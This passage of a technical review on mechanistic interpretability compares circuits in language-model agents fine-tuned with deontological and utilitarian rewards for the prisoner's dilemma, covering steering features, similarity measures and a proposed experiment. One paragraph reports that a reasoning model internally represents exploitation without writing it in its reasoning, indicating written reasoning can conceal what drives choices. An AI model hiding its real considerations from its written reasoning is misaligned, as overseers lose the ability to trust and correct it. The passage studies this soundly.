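Researchers can also follow the steps of a decision in models that write out their reasoning. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model, play 250 games of 30 rounds against five fixed strategies. They interrupted its reasoning after each sentence to ask two multiple-choice questions, one about the opponent's strategy and one about its own next move, and recorded the probability the model gave each answer.

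The table shows how far into its reasoning the model typically settled on an estimate of its opponent, and how reasoning changed its probability of choosing the move with the best long-run payoff for itself. Grim trigger is a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever.

| Opponent | Estimate settles at | Best move, before reasoning | Best move, after reasoning |
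|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 29% | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Always cooperates | 40% | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Random | 67% | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Grim trigger | 82% | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 88% | 0.71 | 0.35 |

The model's choice of move settled much later, at 98 per cent of the way through. Changes in the estimate predicted later changes in the choice better than the reverse. Reasoning helped against every opponent except tit-for-tat, which Tennant and colleagues used in training. Against tit-for-tat, the model increasingly took a run of mutual defections as a sign that its opponent always defected, so it kept defecting.

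After reasoning, the model recognised a random opponent only 26 per cent of the time. It still usually played well against random opponents because it tends to defect when unsure, and defection is the best strategy against random play.

If the moral agents worked in the same two steps, they could share the part that works out what the opponent is doing and differ only in how that result affects the choice, which would be rerouting. The results of Tirapongprasert and colleagues make this plausible but don't favour it over the other views, because they studied only one model with one set of weights. They removed sentences from the model's reasoning to see what depended on them, but didn't change its internal activations. Tennant and colleagues' agents answer immediately with a label, so both steps would have to happen within a single pass through the layers, and may not be separate there.

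Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for ideas that the model did not write down, using a method that estimates which words an internal state is likely to promote later in the text. In one round, words about exploitation appeared among the estimated words 605 tokens before the written reasoning mentioned it. In about 74 per cent of rounds, such words appeared internally but never in the text. The test was lenient, because it counted any of the top 20 words at any point in a long passage. Still, the result suggests that An and Du's models should not be judged by their written reasoning alone, because a copy that writes only about duties could also be responding to outcomes.

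### Features for generosity

The remaining studies use sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a combination of a few "features" chosen from thousands or millions. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. Each feature has a direction in the residual stream, so researchers can strengthen or weaken it while the model runs.

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this to the dictator game, in which one player receives 100 units of money and decides how much to give to a stranger. They called Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either "a generous decision maker" or "a selfish decision maker" and kept the rest of the prompt the same. The generous version gave away 49.1 per cent on average and the selfish one 22.1 per cent. With neither word in the prompt, the model gave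 46.4 per cent.

The researchers selected the 2,048 features that most consistently separated the selfish prompt from the generous one, about 0.024 per cent of the total. When tested on benchmark questions, some of these features were relatively more active on questions that need several steps of reasoning, and others on questions about sentiment, stereotypes and common misconceptions. Copying the values of the 328 reasoning-related features from the selfish run into the generous run lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the two prompts. Copying the 327 features in the other group lowered it by 1.0 point, and copying an equally large random set of the remaining features lowered it by 0.6.

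The effect carried over to other games. Zhang and colleagues combined the features into one steering direction and applied it to prompts that mentioned neither generosity nor selfishness. In the trust game, a player can invest money with a partner who may return some of the proceeds. The model normally invested 16.4 per cent of its money. Steering toward generosity raised this to 43.2 per cent, and steering toward selfishness reduced it to 2.8 per cent. The same steering barely changed the answers to three numerical puzzles, so it wasn't simply making the model prefer larger numbers.

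These results slightly favor the shared-circuit view, because a single set of features at different strengths accounts for much of the difference between generous and selfish play in several games. But the method partly builds in this outcome, because it looks for features that differ between two runs of one model and then measures how much those differences matter. Two trained agents could also produce the same feature with different heads and MLPs. And because the features come from a contrast between the words "generous" and "selfish", they may represent an instruction to behave a certain way, which the moral agents never receive.

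Generosity also differs from the utilitarian reward. In the standard dictator game the players' total is always 100, so an agent that cares only about the total has no reason to prefer one split over another. Zhang and colleagues also tested versions in which the recipient got only a quarter of each unit given, or four times as much. When the recipient got a quarter, every gift lowered the total, so the utilitarian choice was to give nothing, but steering in the generous direction still increased giving. The researchers therefore found something closer to a disposition to give or share than to a calculation of total welfare. This disposition may still be relevant, since Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian agent also seems to have learned a general habit of cooperating.

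### Features that change moves in the prisoner's dilemma

Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, used features to steer play in the prisoner's dilemma. The experiments presented Gemma-2B, an earlier relative of Tennant and colleagues' model, with every possible history of three rounds, 64 in all because each round has four possible outcomes. After each history, the model had to answer "green" to cooperate or "blue" to defect.

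Chojnacki tried adding and subtracting each of the 2,339 Gemma-2B features, out of 16,384 available, that were active somewhere in the prompt. Without steering, the model defected about 55 per cent of the time. Adding a feature associated with sacrifice lowered this to 22 per cent, and subtracting it raised it to 69 per cent. Llama-3-8B defected about 70 per cent of the time without steering. Adding a feature associated with good and bad faith lowered this by about 23 percentage points, to 47 per cent, and subtracting it raised it to 75 per cent. The 28-point reduction Chojnacki reports is the difference between the two steered versions.

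A feature's name is a poor guide to its role in the game. For example, a feature for trust wasn't active on the prompt, and the probability of defection was 47 per cent with it added and 50 per cent with it subtracted. The features with the largest effects were selected from thousands of candidates, so some of their apparent strength may be luck.

Steering shows that a model with no moral training already contains directions that can change its moves. Moral training could strengthen or weaken these directions, as the shared-circuit view would predict. But this is very weak evidence for that view, because a strong push along a direction can change the answer even if training never affects that direction, and Chojnacki did not study any morally trained agents.

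The features for the colours green and blue also had large effects, as expected, since these words were the model's two possible answers. This makes other features harder to interpret. The sacrifice feature, for example, might make the model more willing to give up points, or it might just make "green" more likely. Swapping the colours would separate the two explanations, because the feature should then favour "blue" if it promotes cooperation, but increase defection if it only promotes the word "green".

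## When do two models share a circuit? Measures, controls and a deciding experiment

Suppose a researcher takes a deontological and a utilitarian agent, both tuned from Gemma2-2b-it, and ranks the 234 attention heads and MLPs in each by how much they affect the agent's choice. The two rankings will be similar to some degree, but there is no agreed threshold above which the agents count as sharing a circuit. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) proposes three criteria for a sensible measure of similarity and concludes that no practical measure for today's networks seems to meet all three, so researchers have to combine several imperfect ones.

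### Overlap, ranks, connections and patches

The simplest measure takes the top 20 components from each ranking and counts how many appear on both lists. The Jaccard index turns the count into a fraction:

J = components on both lists / components on either list

Two lists of 20 components that share 15 contain 25 distinct components in total, so J = 0.6. The index is also lower when the circuits differ in size. A circuit of 10 components entirely inside a circuit of 40 scores 0.25, although its containment, the share of the smaller circuit found in the larger one, is 1. Fixing both lists at the same length avoids this problem. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) describes an alternative that puts the two circuits' scores on a common scale and adds up the differences between them, so that important connections count for more.

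A rank correlation uses the whole ranking instead of the top. Researchers can rank the components by direct logit attribution (DLA) in each agent and calculate Spearman's coefficient,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a component's two ranks and n is the number of components. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0. A high value is weak evidence, because most components hardly matter. If the top component in one agent swapped places with the one ranked 117th and nothing else changed, ρ would still be 0.99.

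Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) ran into this problem in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* when they tested two fast ways of estimating patching effects for the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small. The method whose ranking of all the connections agreed better with real patching often found worse circuits, because it was less accurate on the few dozen most important connections.

Researchers can also apply the Jaccard index to connections, where the models should differ if the rerouting view is correct. None of these comparisons shows whether two matching components do the same thing, so the last measure is how well patches from one model work in the other.

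A successful patch does not prove that two models share a circuit. In a related method called stitching, researchers join the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained layer. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that networks trained on the same task under different settings often work well when joined. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) recommends testing compatibility in both directions, because one is not enough. Patching between two agents trained from the same base model is somewhat stricter than stitching, since it needs no trained layer to translate between them.

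A failed patch isn't conclusive either. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying a fine-tuned model's activity within one chosen plane into its base model raised accuracy only from 36.3 to 37.3 per cent, but copying it along a few directions in which the two models differed raised accuracy to 73.0 per cent.

Patching vectors in both directions tests whether they are enough to produce a behaviour in the base model and whether the tuned model needs them. Loos and Eberle did this with their stored vectors, and the two tests agreed for most tasks. But one tuned Llama model's vectors made the base model reason step by step, while the tuned model kept reasoning this way even with the base model's vectors. Patching only from the tuned model into the base model would have suggested that the tuned model's step-by-step reasoning depended on its vectors.

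### Why beating chance is easy

Gemma-2-2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLPs. If each agent's top 20 were a random draw from these 234 components, the lists would share

20 × 20 / 234 ≈ 1.7

components on average. Six or more would match in only about 0.3 per cent of random draws. Six matches would therefore pass a strict significance test even though 14 of the 20 components differed.

That baseline is probably too low, because some MLPs matter for almost any task. If each list contains 12 MLPs and 8 heads, random draws with this mix would share on average 12 × 12 / 26 + 8 × 8 / 208 ≈ 5.8 components, so six matches would be close to chance.

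Almost any overlap between two circuits' connections exceeds chance. Two random sets of 200 from Gemma's roughly 26,500 possible connections would share only one or two. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) compared circuits found with three random seeds on each of four tasks. The typical Jaccard index for a task was between 0.53 and 0.83, or 45 to 243 times the value for random sets. The index of 0.53 was 205 times the chance value, yet nearly half of the distinct connections in the two circuits being compared appeared in only one of them.

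Even with a better-calibrated chance baseline, a high overlap between the moral agents may show only that they started as the same network. Both inherited that network's circuitry for understanding the prompt and choosing between two labels. The 72 object-tracking heads that Prakash and colleagues identified survived training on arithmetic, and much of Gemma's circuitry would presumably survive training on any reward.

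### Two seeds, one reward

A more useful baseline is the overlap between two agents trained on the same reward with different random seeds. The seed sets the adapter's starting values, the order of the data and the moves the model tries. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used such reruns as the control for comparing training recipes. Results varied between runs about twice as much as the usual error bars suggest, because those bars account only for the sampling of test questions.

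Suppose two agents with the same reward share 14 of their top 20 components on average. If a deontological and a utilitarian agent share 13, the choice of reward has made little difference. If they share 6, it has made a large difference, although 6 is still well above 1.7.

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025), a study of image models, shows that the interpretation of a similarity score depends on the baseline. Two models pretrained by different methods and then fine-tuned on bird photographs had a similarity of about 0.80. That score looks high on its own but is lower than the 0.89 or so between two copies of one of the models fine-tuned with different seeds, so the pretraining method did make a difference. The comparison used only two seeds, too few to show how much such scores vary.

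Comparing the adapters' weights directly would be misleading. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) trained LoRA adapters with 15 seeds for a model that predicts brain activity. The weight changes from any two seeds were almost perpendicular (cosine 0.026), yet they altered the model's predictions in nearly the same way (correlation 0.93). LoRA adds the product of two matrices to the original weights, W′ = W + BA. Matrix A starts at random and changes little in training, so adapters with different seeds point in different directions whatever they have learned. Researchers who compare weights should therefore give the deontological and utilitarian agents in each pair the same starting values.

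### A difference that an average hides

Even with the right measure, averaging over prompts can hide how two agents differ. In a toy example, head A carries the opponent's last move to the final position in both agents, and MLP B has the largest effect on the choice. In the utilitarian agent, MLP B's output doesn't depend on head A and always adds 2 to the logit difference. In the deontological agent, it depends on head A's output, adding 2 after the opponent cooperates and −1 after the opponent defects.

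| MLP B's DLA | Deontological agent | Utilitarian agent |
|---|---|---|
| After cooperation | +2.00 | +2.00 |
| After defection | −1.00 | +2.00 |
| Average, 95% of prompts with cooperation | +1.85 | +2.00 |
| Average, 50% of prompts with cooperation | +0.50 | +2.00 |

Averaging DLA over prompts can hide how MLP B differs between the two agents. Its DLA is the same in both after cooperation, but after defection the deontological value is −0.5 times the utilitarian one. Cooperative agents rarely meet a defection in games against tit-for-tat, so averages over prompts from those games are almost the same. A balanced set of prompts gives averages of 0.5 for the deontological agent and 2 for the utilitarian one. Those averages alone would support the shared-circuit view, because they look like one component working at a quarter of its strength. However, no single scaling factor fits the values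 after both cooperation and defection.

Path patching from head A to MLP B then locates the difference. A researcher runs each agent on a defection prompt but feeds MLP B the output that head A produced on the matching cooperation prompt. This raises the logit difference by 3 in the deontological agent and leaves it unchanged in the utilitarian one. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends the method to any number of paths at once, so the researcher can also test whether the opponent's move has any effect through other paths.

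A cross-model patch can help show what training changed. Suppose the researcher copies head A's output on a defection prompt from the deontological agent into the utilitarian one. If nothing changes, one possibility is that the head's output was already the same in both agents and the utilitarian agent's MLP B no longer responds to it. If the utilitarian agent now leans toward defection, its MLP B still responds to the signal, and its own head A must have been producing a weaker one. Copying MLP B's output instead would shift the choice by 3 in both cases, so it could not distinguish them.

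### Exchanging the early and late layers

A coarser test runs the early layers of one model, passes the residual stream to the late layers of the other, and measures all four combinations of early and late layers. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, used it to compare tuned models with their base model.

Zhou trained pairs of LoRA adapters to give identical answers in four formats, such as plain text and JSON. One adapter in each pair learned to respond to ordinary instructions and the other to made-up codes. Both followed the requested format at least 99.8 per cent of the time. But in the adapter trained on codes, the effect of the new late layers depended more on having the matching early layers, by 5.6 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.2 in Llama-3.1-8B.

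This is good evidence that copies of one model can learn the same answers but organise the computation differently. However, the two adapters received different prompts, which the moral agents would not. The difference had the same sign in all six pairs, but its size varied widely with the seed, from 3.1 to 9.5 logits across the three pairs of Qwen adapters.

For the moral agents, write Y(E, L) for the logit difference with early layers E and late layers L, and use D and U for the deontological and utilitarian agents. The interaction is

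I = [Y(E_D, L_D) − Y(E_D, L_U)] − [Y(E_U, L_D) − Y(E_U, L_U)]

Suppose the deontological agent's logit difference on a defection prompt is −1 and the utilitarian agent's is 2, and that researchers divide the layers between head A and MLP B. The simplest version of each view then predicts the following.

| Early layers | Late layers | Separate pathways | Shared circuit, weaker head A in the utilitarian agent | Rerouting, MLP B ignores head A in the utilitarian agent |
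|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Interaction | | −3 | 0 | 0 |

If the pathways are separate, the deontological agent's behavior depends on having both its own early layers and its own late layers, which produces the interaction. In the other two cases the interaction is zero, but the early layers determine the choice in one and the late layers in the other. Real training probably changes both halves, which would blur these patterns, so researchers should repeat the test at several dividing points and treat it as a guide to where to look.

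### Can researchers find the same circuit twice?

Comparing two agents' circuits assumes that each agent has only one circuit to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 different circuits that each computed XOR perfectly, and on average each circuit fitted 536 different logic-gate descriptions.

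Larger toy networks had more valid explanations, while those that learned several functions had fewer. Language models are larger and learn more functions, so these results don't show how many circuits to expect in an agent. But if each agent contains many adequate circuits, one search could find matching circuits in the two agents and another could find circuits that barely overlap.

Circuit search results do vary in real language models. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated standard searches on resampled prompts in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Circuits for the same task in the same model had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. In one case, changing two search settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three, an index of 0.086. The paper tentatively suggests requiring an average index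 of at least 0.8 over 100 resamples before calling a circuit stable.

Some circuits were poor, which was part of the problem. In the name-copying task, the circuits for the instruction-tuned Llama had only 3 to 12 connections and gave a different answer from the full model on 69 to 82 per cent of prompts. It is unsurprising that circuits this incomplete differ. Stable results are possible, however. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which traced how models distinguish living from non-living things, reports overlaps of 0.8 or more across three searches.

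*CircuitSteer* (2026) provides the most relevant figures for the moral agents. It searched Gemma-2-2B for circuits twice for each of two behaviours, using fresh examples. The Jaccard index between the connections found in the two searches was 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy. These circuits link sparse-autoencoder features rather than heads, but the results suggest that two moral agents could have a connection overlap of 0.6 without any real difference between their circuits.

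The wording of the prompt can also affect which circuit is found. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that sentence templates for testing subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and almost not at all between the groups. This seems to conflict with *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, where paraphrasing left an overlap of 0.80. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each prompt, while the other study averaged over many prompts before choosing a circuit. Researchers should therefore compare the agents separately for each wording.

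### Different circuits, same computation

Circuits with different structures can still do the same job. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five Pythia models for the circuit that copies a token from earlier in a sequence, varying only how common the tokens were in the pretraining data. The 75 circuits they found differed in structure, and those for rare tokens were larger.

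They then tested the circuits on each other's prompts. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. As a check, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules that used different components, and their method detected the difference. They didn't look for differences inside a component, where Yuan and colleagues' moral branches lie.

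The tests also depended on keeping only the selected connections. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from a selected component. Doing so here raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points and hid the differences between them.

Before concluding that the moral agents have separate circuits, a researcher should run the utilitarian agent's circuit inside the deontological agent, and the reverse. Hanna and colleagues measure a circuit's faithfulness by keeping its connections active, replacing the signal on all the others with its value from the corrupted prompt, and scoring the result with the same formula as recovery in activation patching. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. Across nine tasks, they found a strong correlation (0.86) between how many components two circuits shared and how faithful one circuit was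 on the other's task. In the middle of the range, though, overlap predicted faithfulness poorly. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming the category of an object had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit had only 0.2 on the category task, probably because the category circuit was much larger. Two number-comparison tasks with a similar overlap, 0.64, had high faithfulness in both directions.

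### Traces of the game itself

Two agents trained on the same narrow task can look alike for reasons unrelated to their rewards. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, such as one trained on false facts about baking. They ran each model and its original version on unrelated web text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens.

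A language model could usually identify the general subject of a model's training from those differences. Given the words associated with them and text generated by steering along them, it was right in 91 per cent of cases. Without this information, the best version was right in 39 per cent, even after asking the trained models 50 questions.

To test whether the traces affected the models' output, Minder and colleagues replaced the activity along each difference with the original model's. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data and, in two of the three models tested, better on ordinary text. They suspect overfitting, in which the model learns to represent something all the time because every training example contains it. Mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly reduced the traces, but some models then learned their intended facts less well. Ordinary chat training left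 few traces or none.

Every example in the moral agents' training is a prisoner's dilemma, so both agents may carry the same trace of the game. This would make their changes from the base model look similar whatever the rewards did. It is unclear how strong this effect would be, because the 33 models learned from written text, whereas Tennant and colleagues' agents learned from rewards for short labels. Loos and Eberle found that fine-tuned behaviour in their models often depended on the stored vectors of a few tokens that were identical in every training example. Most of the game's prompt is also identical every time, so a search limited to the opponent's move and the final position might miss the most important tokens.

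### An experiment that could decide between the views

Researchers could carry out the following design on Gemma2-2b-it with existing methods.

Researchers would compare the base model with LoRA agents, each trained on a selfish, deontological, utilitarian or noise reward. The noise-reward agents would receive a random number for any valid answer and the usual penalty for an invalid one. They would see the same prompts and learn the answer format, but their reward wouldn't favour either move. Components that change as much in these agents as in the deontological and utilitarian ones can't be specific to either ethics.

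Each reward needs about five seeds. To test whether the deontological and utilitarian agents form distinct groups, researchers can shuffle the reward labels and see how often a shuffled grouping separates the agents at least as well as the real one does. Ten agents can form two groups of five in 126 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.008. With three seeds per reward, there are only 10 groupings, and the p-value can't go below 0.1.

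The original game is unsuitable because always cooperating satisfies both moral rewards. Raising the payoff for a lone defection from 4 to 9, while leaving the others at 3, 1 and 0, makes the two rewards conflict. In this version, the opponent repeats its last move, and the deontological reward is the agent's payoff, minus 9 if the agent defects against a cooperator. Each cell gives the reward for cooperating, then the reward for defecting.

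| Opponent's move | Selfish | Deontological | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 / 9 | 3 / 0 | 6 / 9 |
| Defect | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 9 / 2 |

The deontological agent should now copy its opponent's move. The utilitarian agent should play the opposite move, because the pair earns most when exactly one player defects. Both choices depend on the opponent's move, so an attention head that carries this information should matter in both models.

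With these payoffs, mutual cooperation earns less than taking turns exploiting each other, which many definitions of the iterated game rule out. A utilitarian agent could also learn to do the reverse of its opponent without considering the total payoff. Mixing in prompts with the original payoffs would discourage this, because the utilitarian agent should always cooperate in that game and would have to use the payoff table to tell the two games apart. The deontological agent's best policy is the same in both. Prompts should also vary which label means cooperation, so that a preference for a label doesn't look like a preference for a move.

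Researchers should match the agents' performance before comparing their circuits. They could keep only agents that make the intended move on at least 95 per cent of test prompts, and compare those with similar logit differences. Matching overall accuracy is not enough. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives an example of two runs that were each 60 per cent accurate but shared only 20 per cent of their predictions.

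The researchers would search for circuits on half of the prompts and wordings and run every test on the other half, which would include payoffs the agents have never seen. Agents that behave alike on familiar prompts can behave differently on new ones. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) cites several studies in which training runs with different seeds matched on loss and benchmarks but generalised differently.

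Each ablation needs comparison sets, as in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, a good example. It found that removing the top 20 connections did more damage than removing the connections ranked just below them or any of 100 sampled sets. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) recommends at least five random draws when removing random components has a large effect, since a single draw can be unrepresentative. Researchers should also remove the main components before looking for backups. They should include a pair of models already known to use different parts, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did, because a method that can't detect that difference can't rule one out between the moral agents.

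With a different outcome measure, the same design could work for models that write out their reasoning, such as An and Du's. *Alignment is Localized* (2025), for example, swaps one layer at a time between a base and a tuned model and measures the log-probability of a preferred response minus that of a rejected one.

### What each view predicts

The predictions require defining "unused component" in advance. A reasonable definition is a component whose effect is no larger than in the noise-reward agents. In the table, "seed level" means the average overlap between agents with the same reward and different seeds.

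| Test on new prompts | Separate pathways | Shared circuit | Rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of components in use | Well below seed level | At seed level | At seed level |
| Overlap of connections in use | Well below seed level | At seed level | Well below seed level |
| Component outputs, split by the opponent's move | Large in one agent, negligible in the other | One positive factor per component fits both cases | No single factor fits the components whose inputs changed |
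| Removing one agent's main components from both | Disrupts mainly that agent | Disrupts both | Disrupts both |
| Running one agent's circuit in the other | Fails both ways | Works both ways | Fails both ways, although the components match |
| Copying components across, rescaled to the receiving agent's strength | Receiving agent loses its policy | Receiving agent plays as before | Works for heads that carry the opponent's move, fails for the parts that use it |

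The rank correlation of DLA scores is left out because its result could fit any of the three views. Even in a shared circuit, the ranking of components would change if training strengthened some more than others.

The separate-pathways view would be wrong for these agents if removing either agent's main components disrupted both agents about equally and their components overlapped as much as those of two agents with the same reward. A weaker version would still hold if the agents used different units inside the same MLPs, so researchers should repeat the tests on groups of units before rejecting the view entirely.

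The critical test of the shared-circuit view is whether component outputs in one agent are scaled versions of those in the other. Because the agents have opposite policies, a shared circuit would need some components that favour copying the opponent and others that favour doing the reverse. Training would change the balance between them. To test this, scaling factors can be measured on half of the prompts and used to predict component outputs on the rest. If the predictions failed, but the same method worked for pairs of agents trained with the same reward, differences in component strength could not explain the agents' behaviour. Negative factors would also count against the view, because they would mean that a component's effect was reversed, not just stronger or weaker.

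Rerouting requires the two agents to connect their shared components differently. A connection overlap as high as that between seeds of the same agent would refute it, as would a set of constant factors that accounts for the whole difference in play. Confirming it would require finding different connections and using path patching to show that the same head affects the choice through different later components in the two agents, consistently across seeds.

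Comparing the moral agents with the selfish and noise-reward agents would show whether any circuit the moral agents share has much to do with ethics. If the moral agents share no more with each other than with the noise-reward agents, they probably inherited what they share from Gemma. If they share as much with the selfish agents as with each other, the circuit is more likely to be used for playing the game in general.

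Two deontological agents trained from different seeds might differ from each other as much as either differs from a utilitarian one. If so, the reward would not determine which components an agent uses, and a circuit found in one trained pair would describe only those two models.
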